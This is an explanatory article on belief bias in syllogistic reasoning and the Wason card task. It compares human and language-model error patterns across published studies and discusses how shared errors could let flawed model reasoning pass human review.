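# Do language models make human-like reasoning errors, and can overseers catch them?

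## What content effects are and how they are measured

A content effect is a change in reasoning accuracy that occurs when a problem's subject matter changes but its logical form does not. The best known is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument when you believe its conclusion and reject it when you don't, whether or not the conclusion follows. Psychologists have reported this bias in people since at least the 1920s, and language models show it too. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested several models and human volunteers on logic problems and found that both answered more accurately when the content supported the correct inference.

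Content effects matter to anyone who has to check a model's reasoning. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, before they answer. Reasoning models are those trained to write long traces. Oversight means checking what a model does and correcting it where necessary. The reviewer, who may be a person or another AI model, often has only the answer and the trace to go on. If the model has accepted a bad argument because its conclusion is true, the reviewer probably believes the conclusion too and may miss the error.

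### Valid, sound and plausible

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. A conclusion is plausible, or believable, when it agrees with what people know or believe about the world. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so a valid argument can have an implausible conclusion and an invalid argument can have a plausible one.

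Most of the research uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three terms through "all", "some", "no" or "some are not". The table has one syllogism for each combination of validity and plausibility. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) uses the two conflict items, in which validity and plausibility point to different answers. In the other two, they point to the same answer.

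| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All flowers need water. Roses are flowers. So roses need water. | All things with fins live in the desert. Dolphins have fins. So dolphins live in the desert. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All flowers need water. Dolphins need water. So dolphins are flowers. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form. In the bottom row, the dolphin version has true premises and a false conclusion, which proves the form invalid. The rose version is invalid too, but this is much harder to notice because roses are flowers. In the top row, the argument about roses is sound, while the one about the desert is valid but unsound because its first premise is false.

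Someone who accepts the invalid rose argument or rejects the valid desert argument makes a belief-consistent error, which is a wrong judgement that agrees with prior belief.

### The experiments of Evans, Barston and Pollard

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) introduced the standard design in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Belief bias was an old finding by then, but they thought much of the evidence for it was poor. Some studies had found only weak effects, and some had asked the same people to rate believability and validity in one session. Apparent effects of belief could also have come from misread premises. People who read "All A are B" often assume that all B are A as well, and whether they do so depends partly on the content, since nobody concludes from "All dogs are animals" that all animals are dogs.

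To rule this out, Evans and colleagues used only premises that mean the same when their terms are swapped. "No A are B" is equivalent to "No B are A", and "Some C are B" to "Some B are C". Together, "No A are B" and "Some C are B" imply that some C are not A, but not that some A are not C.

Let A be cigarettes, B inexpensive things and C addictive things. The valid conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is easy to believe. If cigarettes and addictive things are swapped, the valid conclusion becomes that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. The invalid problems used the same two conclusions but swapped their premises, so the four types of problem differed little in wording. A separate group of 32 people rated how believable the conclusions were.

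In the first experiment, 24 students each solved four problems, one of each type. The premises appeared in prose passages of about 80 words on topics such as police dogs and smoking. The students were told to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
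|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Later papers tend to repeat the 92% figure for invalid arguments with believable conclusions (Lampinen and colleagues put it at 90%), but it comes from the smallest of the three experiments. The other two found about two thirds, and the average over all 120 students is 71%. The averages for the other three columns are, in order, 89%, 56% and 10%. In the three experiments, students were right on 27%, 48% and 43% of conflict items, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

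The second and third experiments mostly tested other explanations for belief bias. One group saw only the premises, in case the prose had distracted people from them. Another group gave no explanations, in case having to explain their answers had changed what people said. Neither change made a significant difference. The third experiment used stricter instructions, which included "if, and only if", and added syllogisms with the terms in a different arrangement, but belief bias remained large.

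One problem is harder to remove, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. The valid problems with unbelievable conclusions therefore had odd premises too, which might have made people less willing to accept the conclusions. Evans and colleagues replied with recordings of students thinking aloud. When students worked from the premises to the conclusion on these problems, they accepted it 70% of the time, so the odd premises cannot have deterred them much.

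The recordings are also a human counterpart of the chain of thought. Over the three experiments, students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises 68% of the time, compared with 19% for those who rejected it. Those who rejected it also brought in irrelevant information more often (63% against 26%). Evans and colleagues concluded that the explanations were partly the real basis of the decision and partly rationalisation.

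### Wason's card task

The other classic test is the selection task, published by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1968, in which participants decide what evidence would show whether a rule is true. In the version that Lampinen and colleagues describe, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants must choose which cards they need to turn over.

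A card breaks the rule only if it has a D on one side and something other than a 3 on the other, so it is enough to ask whether each card could have both.

- D could be, because the number on its back may not be a 3.
- F could not, because the rule covers only cards with a D.
- 3 could not. With a D on the back it fits the rule, and with any other letter the rule does not apply to it.
- 7 could be, because there may be a D on its back.

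The answer is D and 7. Most of Wason's participants chose D, but they were much more likely to add 3 than 7. This mistake can be described as reading the rule backwards, as "if 3 then D", or as matching bias, which means choosing the cards that the rule names. Both lead to the same cards for this rule.

Content makes a large difference here too. When the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly choose beer and 16. The pattern of cards is the same as before, but the drinking rule is deontic (it concerns what people must or may do), while the rule about letters and numbers is descriptive (it claims that something is the case). Because the two versions differ in the kind of rule as well as the vocabulary, a content effect on this task is harder to interpret than one on syllogisms.

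### A score for the content effect

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) express the content effect for syllogisms as a single number. They built 1,280 syllogisms by filling each of the 64 possible pairs of premises with ten sets of nested terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a true conclusion and once with a false one. They tested models on 30% of these syllogisms. In the simplest condition, the model had to reply with one word, "valid" or "invalid".

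Let A stand for accuracy on one of the four types of item. The content-effect score is the mean of two gaps:

CE = ½ × [ (A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)) ]

The first gap is the advantage that a plausible conclusion gives on valid arguments. The second is the advantage that an implausible conclusion gives on invalid ones. Take Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answering directly:

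- on valid items, 100.00 − 60.92 = 39.08 points
- on invalid items, 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points
- the mean is 34.81 points, so CE = 0.348

A content effect (CE) score of 1 means that plausibility alone decides the answer, 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and a negative score means a bias against plausible conclusions. A score of 0 does not imply good reasoning, because a model that calls every argument valid or guesses at random also scores 0. CE is therefore informative only alongside accuracy, which was 81.62% for Qwen2.5-32B.

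CE is the average difference in how often the model answers "valid" to plausible and to implausible items, because accuracy on invalid items is the share of arguments that the model did not call valid. This makes CE easy to calculate for people as well. The experiments of Evans and colleagues give about 0.65, 0.39 and 0.50. These values are not directly comparable with the model's 0.348, since the students saw only a few forms of syllogism and the model saw all 64 pairs of premises.

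Maraia and colleagues measure the gap in accuracy between items where logic and belief agree and items where they conflict. When the four types of item are equally common, this gap is the same size as CE. But they take its absolute value, so a model that overcorrects and rejects plausible conclusions gets the same score as one with ordinary belief bias. Someone testing a remedy for belief bias should keep the sign to detect overcorrection.

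### Sensitivity and the readiness to say "valid"

CE measures the size of the effect, but two different faults could cause it. When the conclusion is plausible, a model might be worse at telling valid from invalid arguments, or it might tell them apart just as well but answer "valid" more often. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception and memory, distinguishes between these faults.

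The theory assumes that every argument gives the reasoner some impression of strength, and that the reasoner answers "valid" when the impression passes a threshold. Valid arguments give stronger impressions on average, but not always, so the strengths form two overlapping bell curves. A hit is a valid argument that the reasoner calls valid. A false alarm is an invalid argument that the reasoner calls valid. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

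d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [ z(H) + z(F) ]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. At 0 the reasoner cannot tell valid from invalid at all. The criterion c is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the reasoner says "valid" readily, and a positive c means that it takes a lot of persuading.

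To apply this to Qwen2.5-32B, we have to adjust its hit rate on plausible items, which is 100%, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction is to count half a miss. The published percentages fit a group of 75 valid and plausible items, so the corrected hit rate is 74.5 out of 75, or 99.33%. Each false-alarm rate is 100% minus the accuracy on invalid items.

| Conclusion | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
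|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 99.33% (corrected) | 32.50% | 2.48 + 0.45 = 2.93 | −½ × (2.48 − 0.45) = −1.01 |
| Implausible | 60.92% | 1.96% | 0.28 + 2.06 = 2.34 | −½ × (0.28 − 2.06) = +0.89 |

The criterion moves by 1.9 standard deviations, from very lenient to quite strict, while sensitivity changes by only 0.6. Even the 0.6 is unreliable, because if the model had missed just one of the 75 items, d′ for plausible conclusions would be 2.67 and the difference would shrink to about 0.3. Another standard correction, which adds half a count to every cell, gives similar results (d′ of 2.9 and 2.2, c of −1.0 and +0.85).

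The bias in this model is mostly a change in how readily it says "valid". Changing the criterion c alone comes close to reproducing the model's responses. Suppose that d′ is 2.6 for both kinds of conclusion and only c changes, from −0.95 to +0.95. The predicted hit rates are then 99% and 64%, the predicted false-alarm rates are 36% and 1%, and the resulting CE is 0.351.

The model's approval is much less reliable for a reviewer when an argument's conclusion is plausible. The percentages are consistent with the model being wrong about 39 of the 114 arguments it approved with plausible conclusions, compared with 2 of the 55 it approved with implausible ones. These proportions depend on how many invalid arguments the test contains.

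The calculation also shows a weakness of CE. If the shift in the criterion stays the same but d′ rises from 2.6 to 4, CE falls from 0.351 to 0.145. A better reasoner therefore looks much less biased, even if its pull towards plausible conclusions is just as strong. When a newer model has a lower CE than an older one, it is worth calculating c before concluding that the pull has weakened.

### The dispute over the human data

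Psychologists have argued over the same question about people. In the first experiment of Evans and colleagues, students accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. People seem to reason better about conclusions they do not believe, perhaps because they accept what they agree with without checking and examine only the rest. Evans and colleagues considered this explanation but preferred two others. People may not grasp that a conclusion can be compatible with the premises without following from them. Or the unbelievable conclusions may not have been unbelievable enough, since raters put them only about a point below the middle of a seven-point scale.

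All these explanations assume that there is a difference in reasoning to explain, and subtracting percentages is an unreliable way to find one. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) imagine two people who are equally able to tell valid arguments from invalid ones (both have a sensitivity, d′, of 1). The stricter one accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, a difference of 24 points. The more lenient one accepts 84% and 50%, a difference of 34 points, so subtraction would wrongly rate the lenient person as the better reasoner.

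Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, built an early statistical model that separates reasoning from response bias. They found that the data from 22 earlier studies were too sparse to decide between theories of belief bias, but their own results were consistent with the view that belief affects how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

Dube, Rotello and Heit disagreed in 2010. They asked people how confident they were in each answer, to trace how hits and false alarms rise together as the threshold drops. According to Trippas and colleagues, the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve. On this account, belief moved people along the curve without changing their ability to discriminate, so belief bias was only response bias. Klauer and colleagues replied that the relation between hits and false alarms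 is a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most studies.

Trippas and colleagues then reanalysed 22 studies with confidence ratings, covering 993 people, and allowed for differences between people and between syllogisms. Believability did not generally affect people's ability to tell valid from invalid syllogisms. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) used a different signal detection model and reached the conclusion in their title, *Belief bias is response bias*. The evidence now favours response bias as the main explanation, though with exceptions. *The neural correlates of belief bias* reviews earlier work in which belief also affected accuracy among people of higher cognitive ability, on complex syllogisms and when there was no time limit.

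The pooled percentages from the original experiments do give a higher d′ for unbelievable conclusions than for believable ones every time (1.3 against 0, 1.4 against 0.7, and 1.6 against 0.9). But pooling can create such differences. The strict and the lenient person above each have a d′ of 1, yet averaging their results gives 57% hits and 28% false alarms, which is a d′ of 0.76. If students varied more in their strictness about believable conclusions than about unbelievable ones, pooling would produce the kind of gap that Evans and colleagues found.

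The same caution applies to Qwen2.5-32B, whose figures pool easy and hard forms of syllogism. The formulas for d′ and c also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Trippas and colleagues found no systematic departure from this assumption in people, but language models could differ. The shift in the criterion is large enough to trust despite these problems, but the difference in sensitivity is too small.

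### Choices that change the result

**Empty terms.** Bertolazzi and colleagues count this argument as valid: all labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines. The conclusion follows only if labradors exist. Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, assumes they do. Modern logic does not make this assumption, and in modern logic "All unicorns are hairy animals" is true even though there are no unicorns. As a result, 24 forms of syllogism are valid in traditional logic but only 15 in modern logic.

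*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the choice of standard. Models were given 9,600 syllogisms in the 24 traditionally valid forms, and the same answers were scored by both standards. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 62.5% by the traditional standard and 100% by the modern one, because it accepted the 15 forms that both standards allow and rejected the other nine. Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model that accepted nearly everything, got 100% by the traditional standard and 62.5% by the modern one. Someone who saw only the traditional scores would have wrongly ranked Qwen3-0.6B above GPT-5.

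Bertolazzi and colleagues assumed that every term has members and allowed the conclusion to mention its terms in either order. On those assumptions, 27 of the 64 pairs of premises have a valid conclusion. (The figure of 24 counts whole arguments, not pairs of premises.) Their prompt did not mention the assumption about members. A model that follows the modern convention would be marked wrong on valid items for reasons unrelated to belief, and without a stated convention a model might rely on plausibility instead. Testers can avoid both problems by stating the convention in the prompt or leaving out the nine disputed forms.

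Prompt wording can cause similar trouble. In one of the three prompts they tried, Bertolazzi and colleagues asked about the argument's "logical soundness". Strictly, a sound argument must have a true conclusion, so it would be correct to reject every valid argument with a false one. But the wording mattered little for Qwen2.5-32B, whose CE averaged 0.341 over the three prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.035.

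The measured size of a content effect can depend on which answers the test allows. Before 1983, Revlin and Leirer had reported that people were right more than 67% of the time when logic and belief conflicted. Evans and colleagues found 27% in their first experiment, and they attributed part of the difference to the earlier work's multiple-choice format. In one of the earlier problems, about Arabian sheikhs and US governors, the tempting answer was that no sheikhs are governors, and the correct answer was that some sheikhs are not governors. Both are true in the real world, so people could choose the correct one without overcoming a belief. Asking people to accept or reject a single conclusion avoids this problem.

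In the card task, Lampinen and colleagues made both people and models choose exactly two cards, which gives a random guess a one in six chance of being right. If they could choose any number of the four cards, including none, the chance would be one in sixteen. The restriction also rules out some mistakes, such as turning over only the D, so results from the two formats need separate baselines.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Lampinen and colleagues used these probabilities to compare the permitted answers to each question. Because some phrases are more common than others whatever the question, they measured how much the question raised each answer's probability above its level in a neutral context, and took the answer with the largest rise as the model's choice. This is called the DC-PMI correction.

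Without the correction, several models called every syllogism valid. Such a model has a CE of zero, even if belief affects its probabilities. The models that still gave both answers showed content effects as before. On the card task, leaving out the correction made some models more accurate and in some cases made their errors more like human ones. This fits signal detection theory. If the neutral context is the same for every item, the correction moves the threshold equally for all of them, which changes how often the model says "valid" but not how well it distinguishes valid from invalid arguments. The direction of a content effect is therefore a more robust finding than overall accuracy or the exact mix of errors.

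The classic problems appear all over the internet, usually with the solution, so a model that answers "D and 7" may be remembering the puzzle. Lampinen and colleagues therefore wrote new problems with the same designs. One of their realistic rules is that passengers travelling outside the US must have shown a passport, and one of their arbitrary rules is that cards with a plural word have a positive emotion. The new problems also required new human data, because the existing acceptance rates were for the old ones. The team collected answers from 625 people and later from another 360. Participants also rated how believable the rules and conclusions were, and found the realistic rules and belief-consistent conclusions much more plausible than the others.

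## How model and human errors compare on syllogisms

The errors of people and language models can be similar to different degrees. At the weakest degree, both are less accurate, on average, on items where logic and belief conflict than on items where they agree. At a stronger degree, both find the same individual items hard, so an argument that fools many people also fools models more often than other arguments of its type do. At the strongest, people and models give the same wrong answers, which researchers can detect only if each problem offers several wrong answers to choose from.

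If models and people err under the same conditions but on different arguments, a reviewer who is as biased as the model may still catch many of its mistakes. But if they give the same wrong answers, a reviewer who works through the problem independently may repeat the model's mistake and take the agreement as confirmation.

### People and models on the same arguments

Most later comparisons start from an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. The first version, in 2022, had no human participants. In 2023 they added some and adapted the problems so that people and models were given nearly the same text. For the syllogisms, they wrote 12 sets of four arguments, one of each type. Each set used the same three terms, such as reptiles, animals and flowers. Each person judged one syllogism, and the arguments with real words received 638 judgements in total, or about 13 each.

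The team tested Chinchilla from DeepMind, GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and three versions of Google's PaLM 2: PaLM 2-M, the larger PaLM 2-L, and Flan-PaLM 2, which is PaLM 2-L with extra training in following instructions. All five models showed the content effect. The published regressions imply that Chinchilla was right on 75% of items where logic and belief agreed and 44% of items where they conflicted. PaLM 2-M scored 85% and 27%, and Flan-PaLM 2 scored 92% and 50%. Each percentage is based on 48 judgements.

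The human participants, like the students Evans and colleagues tested, paid more attention to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. Lampinen and colleagues checked whether the models shared this pattern by looking for an interaction between the content effect and believability. They found one in PaLM 2-L, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, but not in Chinchilla or PaLM 2-M.

This interaction measures the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, because whether a conclusion is believable and whether belief supports the right answer together determine whether the argument is valid. It therefore detects a general lean towards answering "valid". Flan-PaLM 2 is an extreme case. Its published statistics are consistent with it accepting all 48 valid arguments and all 24 invalid ones with believable conclusions, and rejecting 20 of the 24 invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions.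 Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M had no such lean, so belief shifted their answers about as much towards "invalid" as towards "valid".

Human accuracy on individual items also predicted model accuracy, even after controlling for condition (t(345) = 4.98). When people scored 10 points higher on one item than another, the models scored about 5 points higher. But arguments in the same condition can differ in logical form as well as in how plausible their conclusions are, and the analysis included arguments made of nonsense words. A logical form that is hard for both people and models would contribute to this correlation even if belief had no effect.

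Models were also less confident on items where people were slower. Confidence here is the difference in log probability between the model's preferred answer and the alternative. The association held after controlling for condition and correctness, but on syllogisms it was weak and only just significant (t(353) = −2.03).

Five worked examples in the prompt reduced the content effect only slightly, though the team tested this only on Chinchilla. Changing the task format seems to have reduced it more. When Chinchilla had to pick the correct conclusion from all the possible ones, instead of judging a single conclusion, it performed far above chance and showed relatively little bias. Lampinen and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that people are less biased when they choose between a valid and an invalid argument.

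### When a problem has several wrong answers

A "valid or invalid" question has only one wrong answer, so the experiment above cannot show whether people and models make the same mistake. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) can show this because its problems gave two premises and nine options: the eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". The human data came from an online experiment in which 139 people had answered one problem for each of the 64 pairs of premises. The models, four sizes of PaLM 2, wrote out their reasoning before choosing.

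On the 27 pairs with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time. The two largest models did better, and the best reached about 75%. This comparison leaves out the other 37 pairs, where the right answer is "nothing follows". People are reluctant to give that answer, but the models almost never gave it, so the models' accuracy on those pairs was close to zero. A model that scores 75% on the 27 pairs and 0% on the rest gets about 32% overall, so the finding that larger models are more logical than people applies only to pairs with a valid conclusion.

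Some of the models' mistakes resembled human ones. Take the premises "No artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists". Most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists (the bakers) are not artists, but only 3% of human answers gave it. PaLM 2 models of every size also did very badly on these premises. Eisape and colleagues identified the three pairs of premises on which people most consistently agree on a wrong answer, and the models were also confidently wrong on all three. Larger models matched the human pattern of confident errors more closely than smaller ones.

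Across all the options, not just those three fallacies, how often people chose each conclusion correlated fairly highly with how often the models did. People's choices had a relatively low correlation with a perfect logician's, because a perfect logician makes none of their mistakes. The order of the terms, though logically irrelevant, also influenced both people and models. When the premises run from A to B and then from B to C, both prefer conclusions that run from A to C. This preference was somewhat stronger in the models.

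Even the PaLM 2 models' errors only partly matched people's. The premises these models got wrong were also hard for people, but the larger models solved several that people mostly get wrong. For example, "Some B are A" and "No B are C" imply that some A are not C. People did barely better than chance on this pair, while the two largest models did far better.

The study by Eisape and colleagues is the best evidence that people and models give the same wrong answers, but it did not test for belief bias. The researchers chose terms with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that no conclusion would seem more believable than another.

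### Hard forms without belief bias

*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) kept the nine answer options and again varied whether conclusions were believable. It tested 12 open models from two families, Pythia and Meta's LLaMA. The believable problems covered all 64 pairs of premises, but the unbelievable ones covered only the 27 pairs with a valid conclusion. The experiment can therefore show whether models avoid valid but unbelievable conclusions, but it has no matched test of the more common human error, accepting invalid but believable ones.

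Ten of the 12 models did worse on valid problems when the conclusion was unbelievable. LLaMA-3 8B fell from 71% to 53%. Several of the other drops were only a few points on 270 problems, which is too small a difference to draw conclusions from.

The team used pooled results from six human studies, in which people were right on 45% of problems with a valid conclusion and 41% of those without one. They ranked the 27 pairs of premises by how hard each was for people and for each model. The ranking for the LLaMA-3 70B model trained to follow instructions was closest to the human one, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But this was one of the two models that did not do worse on unbelievable conclusions, scoring 54% on the believable set and 57% on the unbelievable one. So a model can have trouble with the same forms as people without showing this part of belief bias.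 This supports the worry that the item-by-item correlation in Lampinen and colleagues' study may partly reflect the difficulty of the forms.

Worked examples had less discouraging results in the same experiment. When the prompt included five solved problems about nonsense words, the gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions for LLaMA-3 8B shrank from 18 points to between 4 and 5. However, the largest Pythia model had no gap without examples and a gap of about 5 points with them. Whether examples help seems to depend on the model, so the result for Chinchilla should not be generalised.

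### The Japanese evidence

In some datasets, models and people do not even find the same conditions hard. NeuBAROCO is a set of syllogisms in Japanese and English, adapted from a reasoning test that Japanese psychologists had already given to large numbers of people. The first study, *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (Ando, Morishita and colleagues, 2023), asked models whether the premises of 375 problems entailed the conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. In English, GPT-3.5 was right on 57% of the problems that agreed with common sense and 31% of those that did not. It scored 61% when the terms were letters such as A and B, which suggests that unbelievable content hurt it more than believable content helped. The Japanese results were similar. The study did not directly compare models with people.

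In *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2024) enlarged the set to 790 problems. GPT-4 still had a gap, 76% against 62% in English and 77% against 61% in Japanese. They also gave models 80 multiple-choice problems for which they had scores from 440 people who had read the problems in Japanese.

| | Language | Agrees with common sense | Conflicts with common sense |
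|---|---|---|---|
| People | Japanese | 51.2% | 59.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Japanese | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | English | 72.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | Japanese | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4 | English | 90.0% | 80.0% |

People did slightly better when the content conflicted with common sense, while GPT-3.5 did far worse in English. The Japanese participants may still have shown belief bias. A problem counted as conflicting if any of its sentences was odd, even a premise, and the two groups of problems did not have matched logical forms, so the conflicting ones may simply have been easier. The model scores on conflicting problems also rest on about 20 problems, so a single answer moves them by 5 points. Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established method for comparing human and model accuracy on such tests. Still, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by 47.5 points in English and 5 points in Japanese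 on translations of the same problems, which is a reason not to treat a content effect as a fixed property of a model.

Members of the same group have since asked whether it is fair to criticise models for these errors. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, point out that people also reason by abduction, drawing tentative conclusions from limited information. By that standard, guessing that roses are flowers because both need water is not foolish. But a reviewer who asks what must follow still has to count that guess as an error.

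### What newer models do

The widest recent comparison is *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026; posted December 2025). The researchers tested 14 models on 160 problems, made by presenting each of 40 syllogisms in its original form, with nonsense words, with the premises swapped, and with both changes. There were no human participants, so the results can only show whether the conditions that are hard for people are also hard for models.

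Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. That gap overstates the effect of belief, because the team counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A program that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% on the "agree" group and 26% on the "conflict" group, an apparent belief bias of 52 points.

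The published scores allow a rough correction. Let H be the share of valid arguments that a model accepts and R the share of invalid arguments that it rejects. If belief made no difference, the mix of problems would still produce this gap:

expected gap = (64/82 − 20/78) × (R − H) ≈ 0.524 × (R − H)

Llama 3.2 3B accepted 16% of valid arguments and rejected 98% of invalid ones, a difference of 82 points. The expected gap is therefore 0.524 × 82, or about 43 points, and the reported gap was 47.

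| Model | Accuracy | Reported gap (points) | Gap expected without belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0% | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 96.0% | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | +7.9 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | +12.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 79.4% | −7.9 | −9.5 |
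| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | +28.0 | +29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | +31.6 | +23.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | −13.7 | −24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | +12.9 | +13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | +46.9 | +42.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9% | +20.8 | +10.0 |

On this estimate, about 7 of the 10.8 points come from the mix of problems, which leaves about 4 for belief. The effect on problems with real words could be twice as large, because half the problems use nonsense words, which belief cannot affect. The correction also changes which models look biased. Most of the gap for Llama 3.2 3B disappears, and Gemma 3 27B, which seemed biased against believable conclusions, favours them after correcting for its tendency to accept almost anything. The estimate assumes that a model has the same tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid" on real and nonsense words, so small differences between the last two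 columns mean little.

A balanced set of problems does not need such a correction. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes one, the competition's 960 syllogisms, which evenly cover the four combinations of validity and believability.

Poddar and colleagues asked the models whether each conclusion followed, without mentioning plausibility. A perfect logician's answers would match the believability labels on 82 of the 160 problems (51%). The best models' answers matched them about 52% of the time, so this result doesn't support the paper's further conclusion that these models struggle to judge plausibility.

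In their prompting tests, four solved examples, including one designed as a belief trap, lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 79.1%. The drop was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0495), and a test across all four prompt styles found no overall difference. Because these results concern accuracy, they don't show whether examples make belief bias larger or smaller.

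The four most accurate models have almost no gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer than five errors per thousand answers. But the signal detection calculation in the previous section showed that a very good reasoner can have a small gap and still be biased towards believable conclusions. On harder arguments, where the logic is less clear to the model, that bias could produce errors again.

The newest models in this comparison date from 2025, and the best of them show almost no belief bias on simple syllogisms. That conclusion does not cover later models, and 2026 studies of related tasks give mixed evidence about them. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic cognitive tests on the latest commercial models and found that they no longer made the bias-related errors reported in earlier studies. *DERELAB* (2026), however, found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations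 of model and reasoning type when models had to update a belief after seeing contrary evidence. Neither result shows how newer models judge syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

### Similar scores from different processes

Models and people can have similar average accuracy but make different errors. PaLM 2-M got 27% of conflict items right in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, as did the students in Evans and colleagues' first 1983 experiment. But across all items, the students were more accurate on valid arguments (69%) than on invalid ones (50%), while PaLM 2-M showed no such difference. Llama 2, an older Meta model, had overall accuracy close to people's in tests by Eisape and colleagues, but it did poorly on premises that people find easy, such as "Some A are B" and "All B are C".

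Models and people may find the same problems hard for different reasons. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi compared the models' answers with the predictions of the atmosphere theory, an old idea from psychology that people pick a conclusion that sounds like the premises: a negative one if either premise is negative, and one with "some" if either premise has "some". This rule predicted 83% of LLaMA-3 8B's mistakes on problems with no valid conclusion, and 63% of its mistakes on the others. It also explains why the model almost never answered "nothing follows", since the rule always supplies a conclusion. But the psychologists Khemlani and Johnson-Laird reviewed the human data and concluded that neither this theory nor rival theories based on simple rules described human reasoning well. LLaMA-3 8B may therefore share some human difficulties but rely more heavily on a shortcut than people do.

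Eisape and colleagues approached the same problem with a computer simulation of a psychological theory, which holds that people imagine a few individuals who fit the premises, read off a conclusion and sometimes look for a counterexample. Larger PaLM 2 models gave answers more like those of simulated reasoners that often search for counterexamples. This held even when the analysis excluded all correct answers, so it was not just a result of larger models being more accurate. But the analysis assumes that the theory applies to language models, and Eisape and colleagues accept that the models may work in some other way.

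If a human reviewer and a model both accept the rose argument, the error gets through review, even if belief swayed one and the wording of the premises swayed the other. The cause of each mistake matters when conditions change, because a new format or worked examples might correct one of them but not the other.

There is good evidence that belief bias makes the same conditions hard for people and for many models up to 2025, though the Japanese data are an exception and the most accurate models barely show the effect. The evidence that the same items are hard for both comes mainly from five older models, and differences in logical form may explain part of the match. The evidence that people and models give the same wrong answers comes from problems about hunters and bakers, where prior beliefs didn't favor any answer.

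## How model and human errors compare on selection tasks

Belief bias makes particular syllogisms hard, but most people struggle with Wason's card task whenever the rule is arbitrary. *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) reports that more than 80% of people fail with standard descriptive rules. With standard deontic rules, more than half choose the right cards. In the best-known example, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people in 1982 to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. According to Nautilus, 75% solved the task.

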